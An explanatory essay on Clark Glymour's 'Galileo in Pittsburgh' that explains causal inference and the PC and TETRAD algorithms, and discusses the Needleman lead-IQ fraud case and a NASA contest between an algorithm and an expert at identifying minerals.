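# Clark Glymour's "Galileo in Pittsburgh": essays on method, expertise and public policy

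## The book, its author and the ideas it assumes

*Galileo in Pittsburgh* (2010) is a collection of thirteen short essays on education, the environment and science by the American philosopher Clark Glymour. Harvard University Press published the 150-page book, which Glymour wrote for general readers. In a typical essay, he describes a policy, a quarrel or a piece of research, often one he was involved in, and draws a lesson about method from it. Schulte (2010), who reviewed the book for the Mathematical Association of America, calls the style breezy and notes that a list of suggested reading gives two or more references for each topic.

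Glymour makes the main claim of *Galileo in Pittsburgh* (2010) in the title essay, which compares two trials. In 1633 the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo for defending the view that the Earth goes round the Sun. About three and a half centuries later Herbert Needleman, the foremost researcher on how lead affects children's intelligence, faced a charge of scientific fraud. According to the publisher's description, Glymour argues that both were disputes over "what methods are legitimate and authoritative". That is, the parties disagreed about which ways of reaching a conclusion are proper and who gets to decide.

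A second, related claim is that the official rules of method are often bad. *Scientific Thinking and Public Policy* (2010), a review in the Singapore policy journal *Ethos*, quotes Glymour's verdict that the Needleman case shows "misguided canons of scientific ethics" resting on mistakes about sound method. It also quotes a more general remark that the official methodology in applied science is sometimes silly, while what researchers really do is often more sensible. The publisher ties the comparison with Galileo to the title essay alone, so reading it as the thesis of the whole book takes some interpretation. The general remark makes that a fair reading, although a collection of this kind does not argue for one thesis throughout.

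### The thirteen essays

Glymour divides the book into three parts, after a preface headed "What this book is about". The part on education has four essays. It opens with "Socialism in one (Indian) nation" and closes with "Cosmic censorship", and between them come "The computer in the classroom" and "David Koresh Middle School: observations on education in America". The publisher highlights two of his positions on schooling. He criticises the statistical arguments against Teach for America, a programme that sends new graduates to teach in poor districts, and he wants high-school science classes to teach the fallacies of Intelligent Design, the doctrine that living things show the work of a designer.

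Four more essays make up the part on the environment. They are "The greatest chemical engineer there ever was: a cautionary tale", the title essay, "Bert's Buick: a conversation on climate change" and "Sacrifice of the lawn". "Bert's Buick" is a dialogue between Glymour and his father-in-law, Bert, who admired Ronald Reagan and large cars. *Ethos*'s reviewer notes that it wanders into immigration, trade and energy. This is presumably where Glymour sets out, and then rejects, the case for a country considering only its own interest when responding to climate change.

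The part on science is the longest, with five essays. "John Henry at NASA" is about testing the expertise of the space agency's scientists. "Total information awareness" and "In and out of Freud's shadow" follow it, and the part ends with "What we have here is a failure to communicate" and "Where software goes to die". The publisher says Glymour puts present-day psychological research in a Platonic cave that Freud dug. In Plato's cave, prisoners watch shadows on a wall and take them for real things.

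Glymour has openly attacked analytic philosophy, the tradition of close argument and conceptual analysis that dominates philosophy departments in the English-speaking world. He did so in a short 2011 manifesto, excerpted in the LessWrong post *philosophy that can be taken seriously by computer scientists*, and in an interview with Sprenger (2013), where he said that universities should let a good part of philosophy wither as a field of research. Readers who know him by reputation might expect the same attack in this book, but none of the thirteen essay titles suggests that subject, and the publisher's description does not mention it.

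### From chemistry to a question about causes

Glymour, born in 1942, went to high school in Butte, Montana, a copper-mining town. In *An Academic Biography* (2019), written at the request of Carnegie Mellon University, he traces his lasting distrust of corporations to those years. The Anaconda Copper Company turned the eastern quarter of Butte into an open pit, and Glymour thinks that people who own mines and factories should have to live beside them. He also recalls spending a summer, at about fifteen, on Spinoza's *Ethics*, which he could not follow, and Darwin's *Origin of Species*, which he understood. The reading left him with a lasting desire to know where the limits of possible knowledge lie and how people can get closer to them.

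Glymour took degrees in philosophy and chemistry at the University of New Mexico. By his own account, he was terrible in the laboratory and knew too little mathematics for theoretical chemistry. During long nights in the laboratory he read *The Direction of Time* by Hans Reichenbach, a philosopher who worked on physics and probability, and decided he could be that kind of philosopher. He then earned a doctorate in history and philosophy of science at Indiana University and taught at Princeton. On the university page *Clark Glymour*, he describes his 1970s work as mainly traditional philosophy of science, especially formal accounts of how evidence confirms a theory.

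Glymour changed direction during a year's leave from Princeton, when he was on a friend's farm in the mountains of western Virginia. There he read papers by two mathematical sociologists, Hubert Blalock and Herbert Costner, who had shown in a few simple examples that statistical patterns in data can be used to distinguish between possible causal explanations. Glymour wondered whether a computer could find all the relevant patterns in any data set and work out which causal explanations could have produced them. He calls it a silly idea that he was too ignorant not to try. By then he had moved to the University of Pittsburgh, where he recruited three graduate students, Kevin Kelly, Richard Scheines and Peter Spirtes.

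In 1984 Carnegie Mellon, also in Pittsburgh, asked Glymour to create a philosophy department, which the university needed in order to have a chapter of the honour society Phi Beta Kappa. He already had a comfortable post, but his students were about to graduate, and the project would have ended when they left. The new job let him hire them. He told Sprenger that the department, unusually, requires a candidate's research to bear on mathematics, empirical science or public policy.

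An episode from those years resembles the quarrels in the book. Glymour taught the introductory course to about two hundred students at a time and wanted to know whether it improved their reasoning. Students ended up in the autumn or winter class more or less at random, so he gave both classes questions from the American law-school entrance test and compared the autumn students at the end of the course with the winter students at the start. He reports a 20% improvement, and says the dean wrote to denounce him for not handing out the standard course-evaluation forms. Glymour is the only source for this story, but the comparison was a good one because the near-random assignment gave some evidence of the course's effect, beyond the student opinions that evaluation forms record.

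### Stained teeth and tea

The essays on lead, schools and NASA assume some ideas about cause and statistics. An example from *Estimating Latent Causal Influences* (Scheines 2001) can introduce them. Tooth stains are a good predictor of how much tea a person will buy, but that doesn't mean a shop could sell more tea by first selling its customers a gum that stains teeth.

For example, suppose that 100 of a town's 200 inhabitants drink tea daily. Most of them have stained teeth, while most of the other 100 have clean teeth.

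| | Stained teeth | Clean teeth |
|---|---|---|
| Tea drinkers | 72 of 80 buy tea | 18 of 20 buy tea |
| Others | 2 of 20 buy tea | 8 of 80 buy tea |
| Whole town | 74 of 100 buy tea | 26 of 100 buy tea |

In the town as a whole, people with stained teeth are almost three times as likely to buy tea, and this correlation works well for prediction. If we give everyone the gum, all 200 people will have stained teeth, but the drinkers will still buy at their old rate of 90% and the others at 10%, so the shop will have 100 customers, as before. Statisticians write the probability that someone buys given that we see stains as P(buys | stained), which is 74% here. The probability that someone buys if we put the stains there is 50%, written P(buys | do(stained)). Policy questions, such as whether to take lead out of paint, are always about this second kind of probability.

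The two differ because of a **confounder**, a common cause of two variables, which makes them vary together even if neither affects the other. Here the confounder is the habit of drinking tea, which stains teeth and also leads people to go to the shop. The difference disappears within each of the first two rows of the table, since 72 of 80 and 18 of 20 are both 90%, and 2 of 20 and 8 of 80 are both 10%. Once we know whether a person drinks tea, looking at their teeth doesn't help us predict what they will buy. This is called **conditional independence**, which means that two variables carry no information about each other once the value of a third is known.

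A **causal graph** is a diagram of such a situation in which arrows run from direct causes to their effects. For the town it looks like this:

stained teeth ← tea habit → buying tea

No arrow joins the teeth to the buying, and so the gum does nothing for sales.

Researchers seldom have a table this tidy, and the usual tool for the same job is **regression**, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one variable while the other listed variables are held fixed. Code stains and habit as 1 for yes and 0 for no. A regression of buying on stains alone gives

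buying = 0.26 + 0.48 × stains,

which looks like a large effect. With the habit on the list as well, the equation becomes

buying = 0.10 + 0 × stains + 0.80 × habit,

and the apparent effect of stains is gone. The weak point is the word "listed". Had nobody asked about tea drinking, the first equation would have been the only one available, and nothing in it would have looked wrong.

A strong statistical result does not help either. Scheines (2008), in *Causation, Statistics, and the Law*, a guide for judges, simulates two studies of an imaginary industrial chemical and liver cancer. In the first, the chemical causes cancer, but only weakly. Exposed people in the sample have 1.29 times the cancer rate of unexposed people, which is not statistically significant, since chance alone would produce a gap that large about 11% of the time. In the second, the chemical is harmless, but poor families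 live closer to the factory and also drink more and eat worse. Exposed people there have 2.3 times the cancer rate, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A court that relied on significance would decide both cases wrongly. When Scheines adjusts for social and economic status, the 2.3 falls to 1.17, which is not statistically significant.

The standard remedy is a randomised trial. If researchers assign the chemical by coin toss, wealth and diet cannot influence who is exposed, and the only systematic difference between the two groups is exposure. But researchers may not deliberately expose children to lead. They have to work with the exposures they find, so an opponent can always name another confounder or object to how they chose the variables on their list.

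### Software that looks for causes

Glymour and his students wanted a method that did not assume the causal graph in advance. They started from results by Blalock, who had worked out what a few causal arrangements of four variables imply for the correlations in data, assuming that every effect is a weighted sum of its causes plus independent noise. Glymour told Sprenger that he looked for a general treatment by asking every quantitative social scientist he could find, searching the literature for a month and writing to a leading graph theorist, but found none.

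The group's first program, TETRAD, relied partly on equations that hold among the correlations of four variables. Suppose that one hidden factor is the only thing connecting four test scores. With weighted sums, the correlation between any two scores is then the product of their separate correlations with the factor, and it follows that

ρ₁₂ρ₃₄ = ρ₁₃ρ₂₄ = ρ₁₄ρ₂₃,

where ρ₁₂ is the correlation of scores 1 and 2, and so on. Psychologists call these tetrad equations. If they fail in the data, a single hidden factor is not the whole story. The group described the program in *Discovering Causal Structure* in 1987.

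A general method also needed a way to find every conditional independence that a graph implies, and a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to do this. The method had to be fast as well, because the number of possible graphs grows so quickly. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, four allow 543, and ten allow more than four billion billion, which is too many for a program to test one at a time. Peter Spirtes found a way to avoid testing them all, and he and Clark Glymour published it in 1991 as the PC algorithm, named after their first names.

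1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. For each pair, look for a set of other variables, possibly empty, that makes the two independent. If there is one, delete the line. In the town, the line between teeth and buying goes, because the tea habit makes them independent.
3. Find two variables with no line between them that both connect to a third. If the set that separated them did not include the third, draw both arrows into it.
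4. Fill in any further arrows that follow from the ones already drawn.

Step 3 depends on the fact that learning about a common effect can make two unrelated causes statistically dependent. For example, a flat battery has nothing to do with an empty tank, but among cars that will not start, those with a full tank are more likely to have a flat battery.

The data on the town do not satisfy the condition in step 3, so the program would return three graphs. The habit may cause both stains and buying; stains may cause the habit, which causes buying; or buying may cause the habit, which causes stains. All three graphs imply the same independence, so we can choose among them only by using outside knowledge about teeth and tea. Scheines tells his judges that a search of this kind finds all the causal hypotheses that we cannot distinguish using the data and background knowledge, and that this is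 sometimes not enough to settle a case.

The method also needs assumptions, of which Scheines names two. Under the Causal Markov Condition, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect, once its immediate causes are known. Under Faithfulness, independence in the data reflects a missing causal connection rather than two influences that happen to cancel exactly. He regards the first as relatively uncontroversial but grants that statisticians have challenged the second. The PC algorithm also assumes that the data include every common cause of the measured variables, which is a strong assumption for a study of children's intelligence.

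Glymour, Spirtes and Scheines set out the theory in *Causation, Prediction and Search* in 1993. Glymour recalls in *An Academic Biography* that it was badly received. By his account, a referee who had not turned the page to read the second half of the PC algorithm reported that it could not do what they claimed, and an econometrician due to comment on a related paper at the American Statistical Association announced that he had not read it because nothing in it could be worth reading. But Glymour accepts that the philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected to the assumptions in good faith, and he and Spirtes thought a critical review by Paul Humphreys and David Freedman worth a published reply in 1997. *Causation, Prediction and Search* had almost 7,000 citations by 2019. When Glymour wrote *Galileo in Pittsburgh*, he had been arguing about legitimate method for most of two decades, and in his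 view statisticians had rejected the work largely because philosophers had done it.

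## The lead and IQ case: who decides which statistical method is honest

Herbert Needleman's work on lead began with the problem of measuring children's long-term exposure. Blood tests are a poor guide because the lead in a child's blood can change a great deal within a day. Baby teeth store lead slowly and steadily, and every child sheds them. In 1972 Needleman reported in *Nature* that children in inner-city Philadelphia had more lead in their teeth than children in the suburbs. Needleman (1992) describes what followed in *Salem Comes to the National Institutes of Health*, whose title compares his case to a witch trial.

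He and his colleagues next studied first- and second-graders in two Massachusetts towns. They compared the children with the most lead in their teeth with those with the least, according to an EBSCO reference article. None of the children had symptoms of lead poisoning. In 1979 the group reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that, after adjustment for several possible confounders, the high-lead children did worse on tests of IQ, language and attention. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, puts the IQ gap at four points.

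By Scheines's account, a 1983 draft from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that the data neither supported nor refuted the claim that lead does harm at such low doses. Needleman then reanalysed the data using regression. He chose among almost 40 possible confounders by **stepwise regression**, which adds or drops variables one at a time according to a significance test. Five remained: the mother's education, the parents' IQ, the mother's and father's ages at the child's birth, and the number of earlier births. With these held fixed, children with more lead still had lower IQs. The new analysis appeared in *Science* in 1985, the agency's scientific advisers accepted it, and Needleman thought the argument was over.

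### The charges and the hearing

Claire Ernhart, a psychologist at Case Western Reserve University, had criticised the 1979 study in print since 1981. She told Education Week (1992) that a group linked to the lead industry had given her about $60,000 a year in research money for about six years. Sandra Scarr, a psychologist at the University of Virginia, had sat on the committee that reviewed Needleman's work for the EPA. In 1990 both were expert witnesses for companies that the government was suing over lead pollution in Midvale, Utah, and they spent two days in Needleman's laboratory examining his printouts. The suit ended in a $63 million settlement. The two psychologists then wrote a long complaint, which a lawyer sent to the National Institutes of Health. The NIH asked Needleman's university, Pittsburgh, to investigate.

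In Needleman's summary, Scarr and Ernhart said that he had not controlled properly for confounders, had chosen his subjects in a biased way, and had run so many tests that some were bound to come out positive by chance. Ernhart also objected that he had left about 100 children out of his final results.

These are serious worries. A researcher who runs twenty independent tests for an effect that doesn't exist has a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% level. Forty possible confounders allow more than a trillion regressions, and a reader who sees only the published one can't know how many others the researcher tried. Choosing subjects after seeing their scores is worse, because dropping a few bright children with high lead would be enough to create an effect. Needleman had also refused to give his original data to the lead industry, though he shared them with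 other scientists.

Fienberg, Glymour and Scheines (2003), in *Expert statistical testimony and epidemiological evidence*, show how much the choice of confounders could matter. When they control for 17 variables besides lead, IQ falls by 0.152 points for each unit of lead, and chance alone would produce an effect that large 5.6% of the time. With only the five confounders selected by stepwise regression, the fall is 0.163 points and the probability is 2.2%. So the selection made the result statistically significant at the conventional 5% level. But the estimated effect hardly changed, which we would not expect if Needleman had produced it by picking convenient confounders.

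A preliminary panel at the University of Pittsburgh reported in December 1991 that it had found no fabrication, falsification or plagiarism by Herbert Needleman. Begley (1992), who obtained the panel's report for the *Newsweek* article *Lead, Lies and Data Tape*, writes that the panel attributed the way he chose children to a "lack of scientific rigor" and called his statistical model "questionable". The university opened a full investigation on that basis. One government fraud investigator told Begley that a misconduct charge is hard to believe when it depends on which model is appropriate.

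Other researchers had already checked the main objections. Scarr, Ernhart and the panel thought that Needleman's model would have shown no effect of lead on IQ if he had included each child's age. Joel Schwartz, a scientist at the EPA, added age to the model and got essentially the same results as Needleman. Schwartz also told Education Week that Needleman's conclusions held when he restored the 100 children missing from the analysis. Hugh Pitcher, an econometrician who had analysed the data at the EPA, told Begley that the study's protocol listed the reasons for excluding children, such as a head injury, and that the researchers excluded them before knowing their IQ scores.

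The full hearing took place on 13 and 14 April 1992. Needleman had gone to court to have it held in public, and almost 400 scientists had signed a petition in support. He produced a line of computer code, printed at the head of every analysis, that selected children by lead level, head injury, past lead poisoning and home language. He believed this proved that he had fixed the criteria in advance. The code shows that the computer applied one rule to every child, but not when the rule was written, so Pitcher's statement is better evidence of the timing. Under questioning, Scarr said of the choice of cases, "I don't know what you did", and agreed with the chairman that she had grounds for suspicion but no specific charge of misconduct.

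On 20 May the board unanimously found no evidence of misconduct. Most of this account of the hearing comes from Needleman, although he quotes the transcript. Scarr complained in a reply, *Of whistleblowers, investigators, and judges*, that Needleman had answered the investigations with sarcasm and with innuendo about the investigators' honesty.

The federal Office of Research Integrity's *ORI Annual Report 1994* (1995) confirms that the office accepted Pittsburgh's conclusion. It also summarises, without names, a case that is almost certainly Needleman's. Two researchers had accused a third of biasing a study on an important public health issue through his choice of subjects and control variables. His university cleared him, but recommended that he correct the published description of his procedures and open the complete data to any interested scholar. The office found that he had reported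 the procedures inaccurately and that a graph supporting his hypothesis had three misplaced points, but judged this insufficient for a finding of misconduct.

### How far the comparison with Galileo holds

In the verdict that Ethos quotes, Glymour blames the affair on "misconceptions about sound scientific method". His own research suggests that he means the belief, held by many scientists, that an honest researcher settles on a model before looking at the data. A causal search algorithm starts with the data and then looks for a model, so if searching were dishonest in itself, TETRAD would be a tool for misconduct. Glymour's approach is to judge a search by how reliably it finds the truth.

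The federal definition of misconduct gives some support to Glymour's comparison of Needleman with Galileo. Besides fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, it covered practices that "seriously deviate from those that are commonly accepted within the scientific community". Under that rule a scientist could get into trouble for using a better method than the usual one, a position rather like Galileo's. But the rule exempted honest differences in the interpretation of data, and Needleman's method was not unusual. According to Scheines, letting a significance test in a regression decide which variables matter was standard practice in epidemiology and social science. Needleman's judges acquitted him, and by 1992 much of official opinion was on his side, since federal agencies had already lowered their limits for lead, partly because of his work.

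A more important weakness of the comparison is that Glymour can answer the complaint that Needleman searched for a model, but that answer does not address the complaint that he described his procedures inaccurately. Whichever statistical method is right, readers need to know which children a researcher left out and why. Anyone who wants to judge a search by its reliability also has to know what the search was. The Pittsburgh panel's objection to a "questionable" model therefore fits Glymour's account well, but its recommendation to correct the published procedures does not.

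### Klepper's objection

Steven Klepper, an economist at Carnegie Mellon, had found a different problem with the 1985 regression. It ignored **measurement error**, the difference between a recorded value and the true one. Suppose that in the town of tea drinkers, one in five people, at random, give the wrong answer when a researcher asks whether they drink tea daily. Among the people recorded as drinkers, 58 of the 68 with stained teeth buy tea, compared with 16 of the 32 with clean teeth, because half of those 32 don't actually drink it daily. Stains again seem to affect buying, even though the researcher has controlled for the recorded habit.

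Needleman's variables were imperfect in the same way. The mother's education, for example, was a proxy for how much stimulation a child received at home. If children in less stimulating homes also take in more lead, a regression that controls only for education will attribute to lead some of the harm caused by low stimulation. Error in the lead measurement itself usually makes the effect of lead look too small.

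Klepper had a technique for putting limits on the true effect of lead, provided that one could limit the error in the other variables. With Needleman's five confounders, the technique required that error account for no more than about 5% of the variation in the father's age. Age was a proxy for whatever physical, emotional and intellectual traits of the father might affect a child's IQ, and although fathers know their age, nobody could guarantee that it measured those traits that accurately. Klepper concluded that the statistical evidence was indecisive.

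### Scheines's reanalysis

Scheines suspected that some of the five confounders did not belong in the equation. His data cover 221 children. The coefficients in the table are in standard deviations, so −0.143 means a child whose lead is one standard deviation higher has an IQ 0.143 standard deviations lower, or about two points.

| | Lead | Mother's education | Parents' IQ | Mother's age | Father's age | Earlier births |
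|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with child's IQ | −0.23 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Regression with all six | −0.143 | 0.219 | 0.247 | 0.237 | −0.204 | −0.159 |
| Regression after TETRAD | −0.177 | 0.251 | 0.253 | – | – | – |
| Allowing for measurement error | −0.215 | 0.332 | 0.321 | – | – | – |

The parents' ages look odd. Neither has much correlation with the child's IQ, yet both have large coefficients in the first regression. Regression can produce false causes like this when it holds the wrong variable fixed. Imagine that older fathers tend to have more children already, and that some unrecorded family trait leads both to more children and to lower IQ scores:

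father's age → earlier births ← family trait → child's IQ

In this imaginary case the father's age is unrelated to the child's IQ. But among families with the same number of earlier births, the trait is less likely when the father is older. Similarly, among cars that will not start, a flat battery is less likely when the tank is empty. Children of older fathers therefore tend to score higher than other children with the same number of earlier births, and a regression that includes earlier births will give the father's age a positive coefficient, even with unlimited data.

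TETRAD treats a variable as a possible direct cause of IQ only if it stays correlated with IQ given every subset of the other measured variables, including the empty subset. This rule is stricter than regression, which checks only one of the 32 subsets for each of the six candidates, the one containing all five others. The rule relies on the two assumptions from Scheines's guide for judges, the Causal Markov Condition and Faithfulness.

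Both parents' ages fail the test at once, because they have no significant correlation with IQ even when nothing is held fixed. Earlier births do have one, −0.17, so the program has to look further. The correlation of births with mother's education is −0.18, and that of education with IQ is 0.41. Holding education fixed gives

(−0.17 − (−0.18 × 0.41)) / √((1 − 0.18²)(1 − 0.41²)) ≈ −0.11.

Scheines gets −0.114, presumably from unrounded figures. Chance alone would produce a correlation that large about 10% of the time, so the program treats it as zero and drops earlier births. The three discarded variables are also the ones that required unreasonable assumptions in Klepper's analysis.

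Lead, the mother's education and the parents' IQ pass the test. Passing does not prove that lead lowers IQ, because a variable also passes if it shares an unmeasured common cause with IQ. TETRAD removed false confounders here, but it can't rule out a real confounder that nobody measured.

Scheines then dealt with the measurement error in the three remaining variables. His model has 13 unknown quantities and the data provide only 10 numbers, so infinitely many solutions fit equally well. He therefore used a Bayesian method, which starts with a prior, a judgment of how plausible each value is before seeing the data, and updates it with the data. Under his prior, error made up about 20% of the variation in measured lead and about 30% of the variation in each of the other two variables. The resulting estimate for lead was −0.215, or a loss of about three IQ points for each standard deviation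 of lead. The 95% range, from −0.420 to −0.038, is entirely below zero. Most of the increase in size from −0.177 comes from correcting for the error in lead itself, since dividing −0.177 by 0.8 gives −0.221.

### How much weight the reanalysis can bear

A correlation that is not statistically significant may still be real. With 221 children, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.114 runs from about −0.24 to 0.02. The data are therefore compatible with no correlation between earlier births and IQ when education is held fixed, but also with one as strong as the original correlation between lead and IQ.

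The case for dropping the parents' ages depends heavily on Faithfulness, which assumes that one influence doesn't hide another by cancelling it. Suppose that the first regression is right, and that IQ falls with the father's age (−0.204) and rises with the mother's (0.237). The two ages have a correlation of 0.85, so children with older fathers usually have older mothers too, which adds 0.85 × 0.237 = 0.201 to the correlation between the father's age and IQ. This almost cancels the father's own influence, so his age would show hardly any correlation with IQ even though it mattered.

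These decisions affect the answer. When Scheines ran the Bayesian analysis with all six variables, the simulation did not converge unless he assumed very little measurement error. With that assumption, the estimates for lead ranged from roughly −0.34 to 0.31, with zero near the middle. He preferred the smaller model but accepted that a full analysis would include the uncertainty about which model is right. He and Needleman guessed parts of its prior, but he also tried several other priors, and the 95% range for lead stayed below zero each time.

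Another difficulty is that Scheines let TETRAD choose the variables from the recorded values and allowed for measurement error only afterwards. He and his colleague Joseph Ramsey later showed that such error can mislead this kind of search. *An Upper Bound for Random Measurement Error in Causal Discovery* (2018) gives a simple example in which exercise burns calories and burning calories reduces weight. If the calorie measurements are bad enough, a researcher may conclude that losing weight causes people to burn calories. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2017), who include Glymour and Spirtes, accept in *Causal Discovery in the Presence of Measurement Error* that measurement error can greatly change the output of search methods. *Independence Testing-Based Approach to Causal Discovery under Measurement Error* (2022) calls it a serious threat in environmental epidemiology, which studies pollutants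 such as lead.

Scheines has a partial defence. Random error weakens a correlation but does not remove it, so a true correlation of zero between the father's age and IQ would still count against a connection. The defence is weaker for earlier births, which the program dropped only after it held the mother's education fixed. Scheines estimates that about 30% of the variation in the mother's education variable is error.

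### The mock trial and the wider evidence

Fienberg, Glymour and Scheines put these arguments into an imaginary lawsuit, in which tenants sue their landlord over lead paint. The tenants' expert presents the regressions and TETRAD's choice of variables. The landlord's expert replies that these analyses omit the father's IQ and the quality of the home. The study had recorded neither, so he fills in the missing correlations from other research. He varies them and the amount of measurement error 10,000 times and never finds a significant effect of lead.

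The tenants' expert answers that correlations from one population may not hold in another. The landlord's expert had put the correlation between lead and home quality at −0.47, the median of seven published studies. The tenants' expert thinks −0.10 is more reasonable for these children, and with his values the effect of lead is significant again. Nobody had measured the true figure in this sample, so the experts were arguing about which guess was better. The tenants' expert also offers a Bayesian analysis with a partly different set of confounders, but it gives weaker support than Scheines got from his three variables. Its estimate for lead is −0.172, but the 95% range extends to 0.117, and if the distribution is roughly bell-shaped, about 12% of the probability lies above zero.

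Fienberg and colleagues find the tenants' rebuttal compelling, though most of the analyses are their own. They say the consistency of many studies leaves little doubt that even low levels of lead harm children's IQ. They cite a 1994 review by Stuart Pocock and colleagues, which covered 14 studies of lead in blood and seven of lead in teeth. It found that when blood lead doubles from 10 to 20 micrograms per decilitre, IQ falls by one or two points on average. Schwartz had made a similar point in 1992, when he told reporters that the EPA no longer used Needleman's study because later work had found effects at even lower levels.

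However, many studies can share the same confounders. Van Landingham (2020) warns that confounding makes it especially hard to extend estimates to low exposures, and that in some cases an outcome has turned out to affect the measure of exposure. For instance, a child who develops slowly might keep putting painted objects in their mouth for longer. Researchers can partly avoid such problems by looking for differences in exposure that do not depend on the child. Gatzke-Kopp and colleagues tried this in 2021 with 849 children, using records of where they had lived during their first three years. They found that lead had small negative effects on IQ and on executive function, the ability to plan and control one's behaviour.

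## Algorithms against expert judgement

Glymour's essay "John Henry at NASA", on testing the agency's experts, is named after the railway worker in an American folk song who races a steam drill with his hammer, wins, and dies of the effort. The essay probably draws on a contest that Glymour ran with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and NASA, though the publisher doesn't name the study. Ramsey, Gazis and colleagues (2002) reported the contest in *Automated Remote Sensing with Near Infrared Reflectance Spectra* and called part of it "a John Henry experiment" in a heading.

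NASA wanted a robot on Mars to recognise carbonates by itself. These minerals often form in water, so they could mark places where life was once possible. A spectrometer measures how much light a rock reflects at each wavelength, and each mineral has its own pattern, or spectrum. But most rocks are mixtures, so the patterns overlap. A trained spectroscopist looks for characteristic dips in the spectrum. Paul Gazis and Ted Roush of NASA had written an expert system, a program that follows rules based on how Roush worked. Glymour's group entered an adapted version of the PC algorithm.

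### From causes to minerals

A car that won't start can illustrate the PC algorithm. Suppose we have records of many mornings, showing whether the car's battery was flat, whether its tank was empty, whether it failed to start and whether its owner was late for work. The program starts with six lines, one between every pair of variables. It first looks for pairs that are unrelated when nothing is held fixed, and deletes the line between battery and tank. Then it holds one variable fixed at a time. Once we know whether the car started, knowing the state of the battery or the tank doesn't help us predict lateness, so the program deletes the lines joining them to lateness.

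Three lines remain, connecting the battery, the tank and the owner's lateness to the failure to start. The program removed the line between battery and tank without holding the failure fixed, so it draws arrows from both to the failure. The last arrow must then run from the failure to the lateness. If it ran the other way, a flat battery and lateness would be separate causes of the failure and would be unrelated in the records as a whole, but owners with flat batteries are late more often.

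In *What Went Wrong?*, Glymour (1998) uses a graph of this shape to show that we can infer the last arrow even when there may be hidden causes. If a hidden factor caused both the failure to start and the lateness, and neither affected the other, a flat battery would again give us no information about lateness.

For the rocks, the group needed only the algorithm's deletions. Glymour and Ramsey explain in *How to Discover Composition with the PC Algorithm* that they left out the stage that draws arrows. They used a library of spectra for 135 pure minerals, 15 of them carbonates. The data table had a column for each mineral, a column for the unknown rock and a row for each wavelength.

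1. Treat all 135 minerals as possible ingredients.
2. Remove each mineral whose spectrum has no significant correlation with the rock's.
3. Remove each mineral whose correlation with the rock disappears when one other remaining mineral is held fixed.
4. Repeat with two others held fixed, then three, until no more minerals drop out. Report the ones that remain.

A mineral that merely resembles calcite, a common carbonate, will correlate with a rock that contains calcite, but the correlation should disappear once calcite is held fixed.

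Regression holds the other 134 minerals fixed at once, which makes its estimates unreliable and sometimes impossible to compute. Carbonates have their most distinctive patterns between 2.0 and 2.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), but the library has only 126 measurements in that interval, fewer than the number of minerals, so the regression will not run. If a rock has three ingredients, the adapted PC algorithm never has to hold more than three minerals fixed at once.

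### The contest

The first test used 21 spectra from a dry lake bed in the Mojave Desert. Geologists in the field, who could examine the rocks as well as the spectra, judged that 13 samples were carbonates and eight were not. Laboratory analysis of eight of the samples gave the same results. The best version of the PC algorithm matched the geologists on 20 of the 21 samples, and the expert system matched them on 17. No version of regression matched them on more than 15, and the simplest version classified every sample as a carbonate.

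The larger test used 192 rock samples from a library at Johns Hopkins University. Roush worked out from written descriptions which samples contained carbonates, and separately tried to identify them from the spectra alone.

| | Carbonates found (of 92) | False alarms (of 100) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roush | 24 | 1 | 69 |
| PC, calcite or dolomite, 2.0–2.5 micrometres | 38 | 3 | 57 |
| PC, calcite or dolomite, whole spectrum | 36 | 6 | 62 |
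| PC, any carbonate, whole spectrum | 38 | 20 | 74 |
| Regression, any carbonate | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| Best method from a commercial package | 36 | 37 | 93 |

Roush rarely raised a false alarm, but he missed about three carbonates in four. The best PC version found 14 more carbonates than he did and raised two more false alarms, so it did better unless one false alarm is worse than seven missed carbonates. That seems unlikely for a robot looking for traces of water. The same version also did best in the desert, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

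However, the winning version of the algorithm itself relied on expert knowledge of where carbonates show up in a spectrum, and it reported a carbonate only if it found calcite or dolomite, the two most common kinds. The version without either restriction made more errors than Roush. In another test, on floor tiles, the program detected seven of eight carbonate readings, compared with two for the expert system, but it also raised between one and four false alarms, while the expert system raised none.

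The John Henry experiment covered all 17 mineral classes in the library. Roush spent about 12 hours on it over four days. Eight classes had too few examples to be informative. For three of the others, the program was nearly as reliable as Roush, with more false alarms but fewer misses.

The human expertise in these results comes from one person, Roush. Glymour and Ramsey suggest that he did badly on the carbonates he had rarely seen, since nearly all natural carbonate deposits on Earth are calcite or dolomite. Roush wondered whether his failures were peculiar to him and hired another spectroscopist to repeat the test, but the second spectroscopist refused and left NASA. The agency later chose instruments that could probe below a rock's surface, and the software never went to Mars. It would fit another essay in the book, "Where software goes to die", but the publisher doesn't say which software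 that essay discusses. The publisher also doesn't summarise "Total information awareness", which shares its name with a Pentagon data-mining programme of the early 2000s.

### The case for automated discovery

Glymour wants to judge any method of discovery as the group judged the mineral program, by how often it gets the right answer and under what conditions. *What Went Wrong?* makes this argument using *The Bell Curve*, the 1994 book in which Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence, as measured by IQ tests, influences much of how people's lives turn out. Glymour thinks Herrnstein and Murray used bad tools competently. Statisticians had worked out when their methods for estimating a number or testing a given hypothesis would converge on the truth, but had not done this for the methods researchers use to choose a hypothesis. He suggests that one reason is a belief that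 theories should come from experts and not from algorithms.

One of his examples is how Herrnstein and Murray handled education. They looked at people with the same amount of schooling to separate its effect from that of IQ. But if determination helps people both finish a degree and keep a job, graduates with lower IQs will tend to be more determined, which will hide part of any advantage that IQ gives. Other hidden factors could cause an error in the opposite direction.

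Glymour then asks what a search program could infer if the causal account in *The Bell Curve* were true and the data were perfect. The independences in the data would still leave open whether IQ had any influence on the outcome. He concludes that the book's formal analyses support no causal claim. A program that reports this uncertainty is useful because a regression on the same data would have produced an estimate that looked certain.

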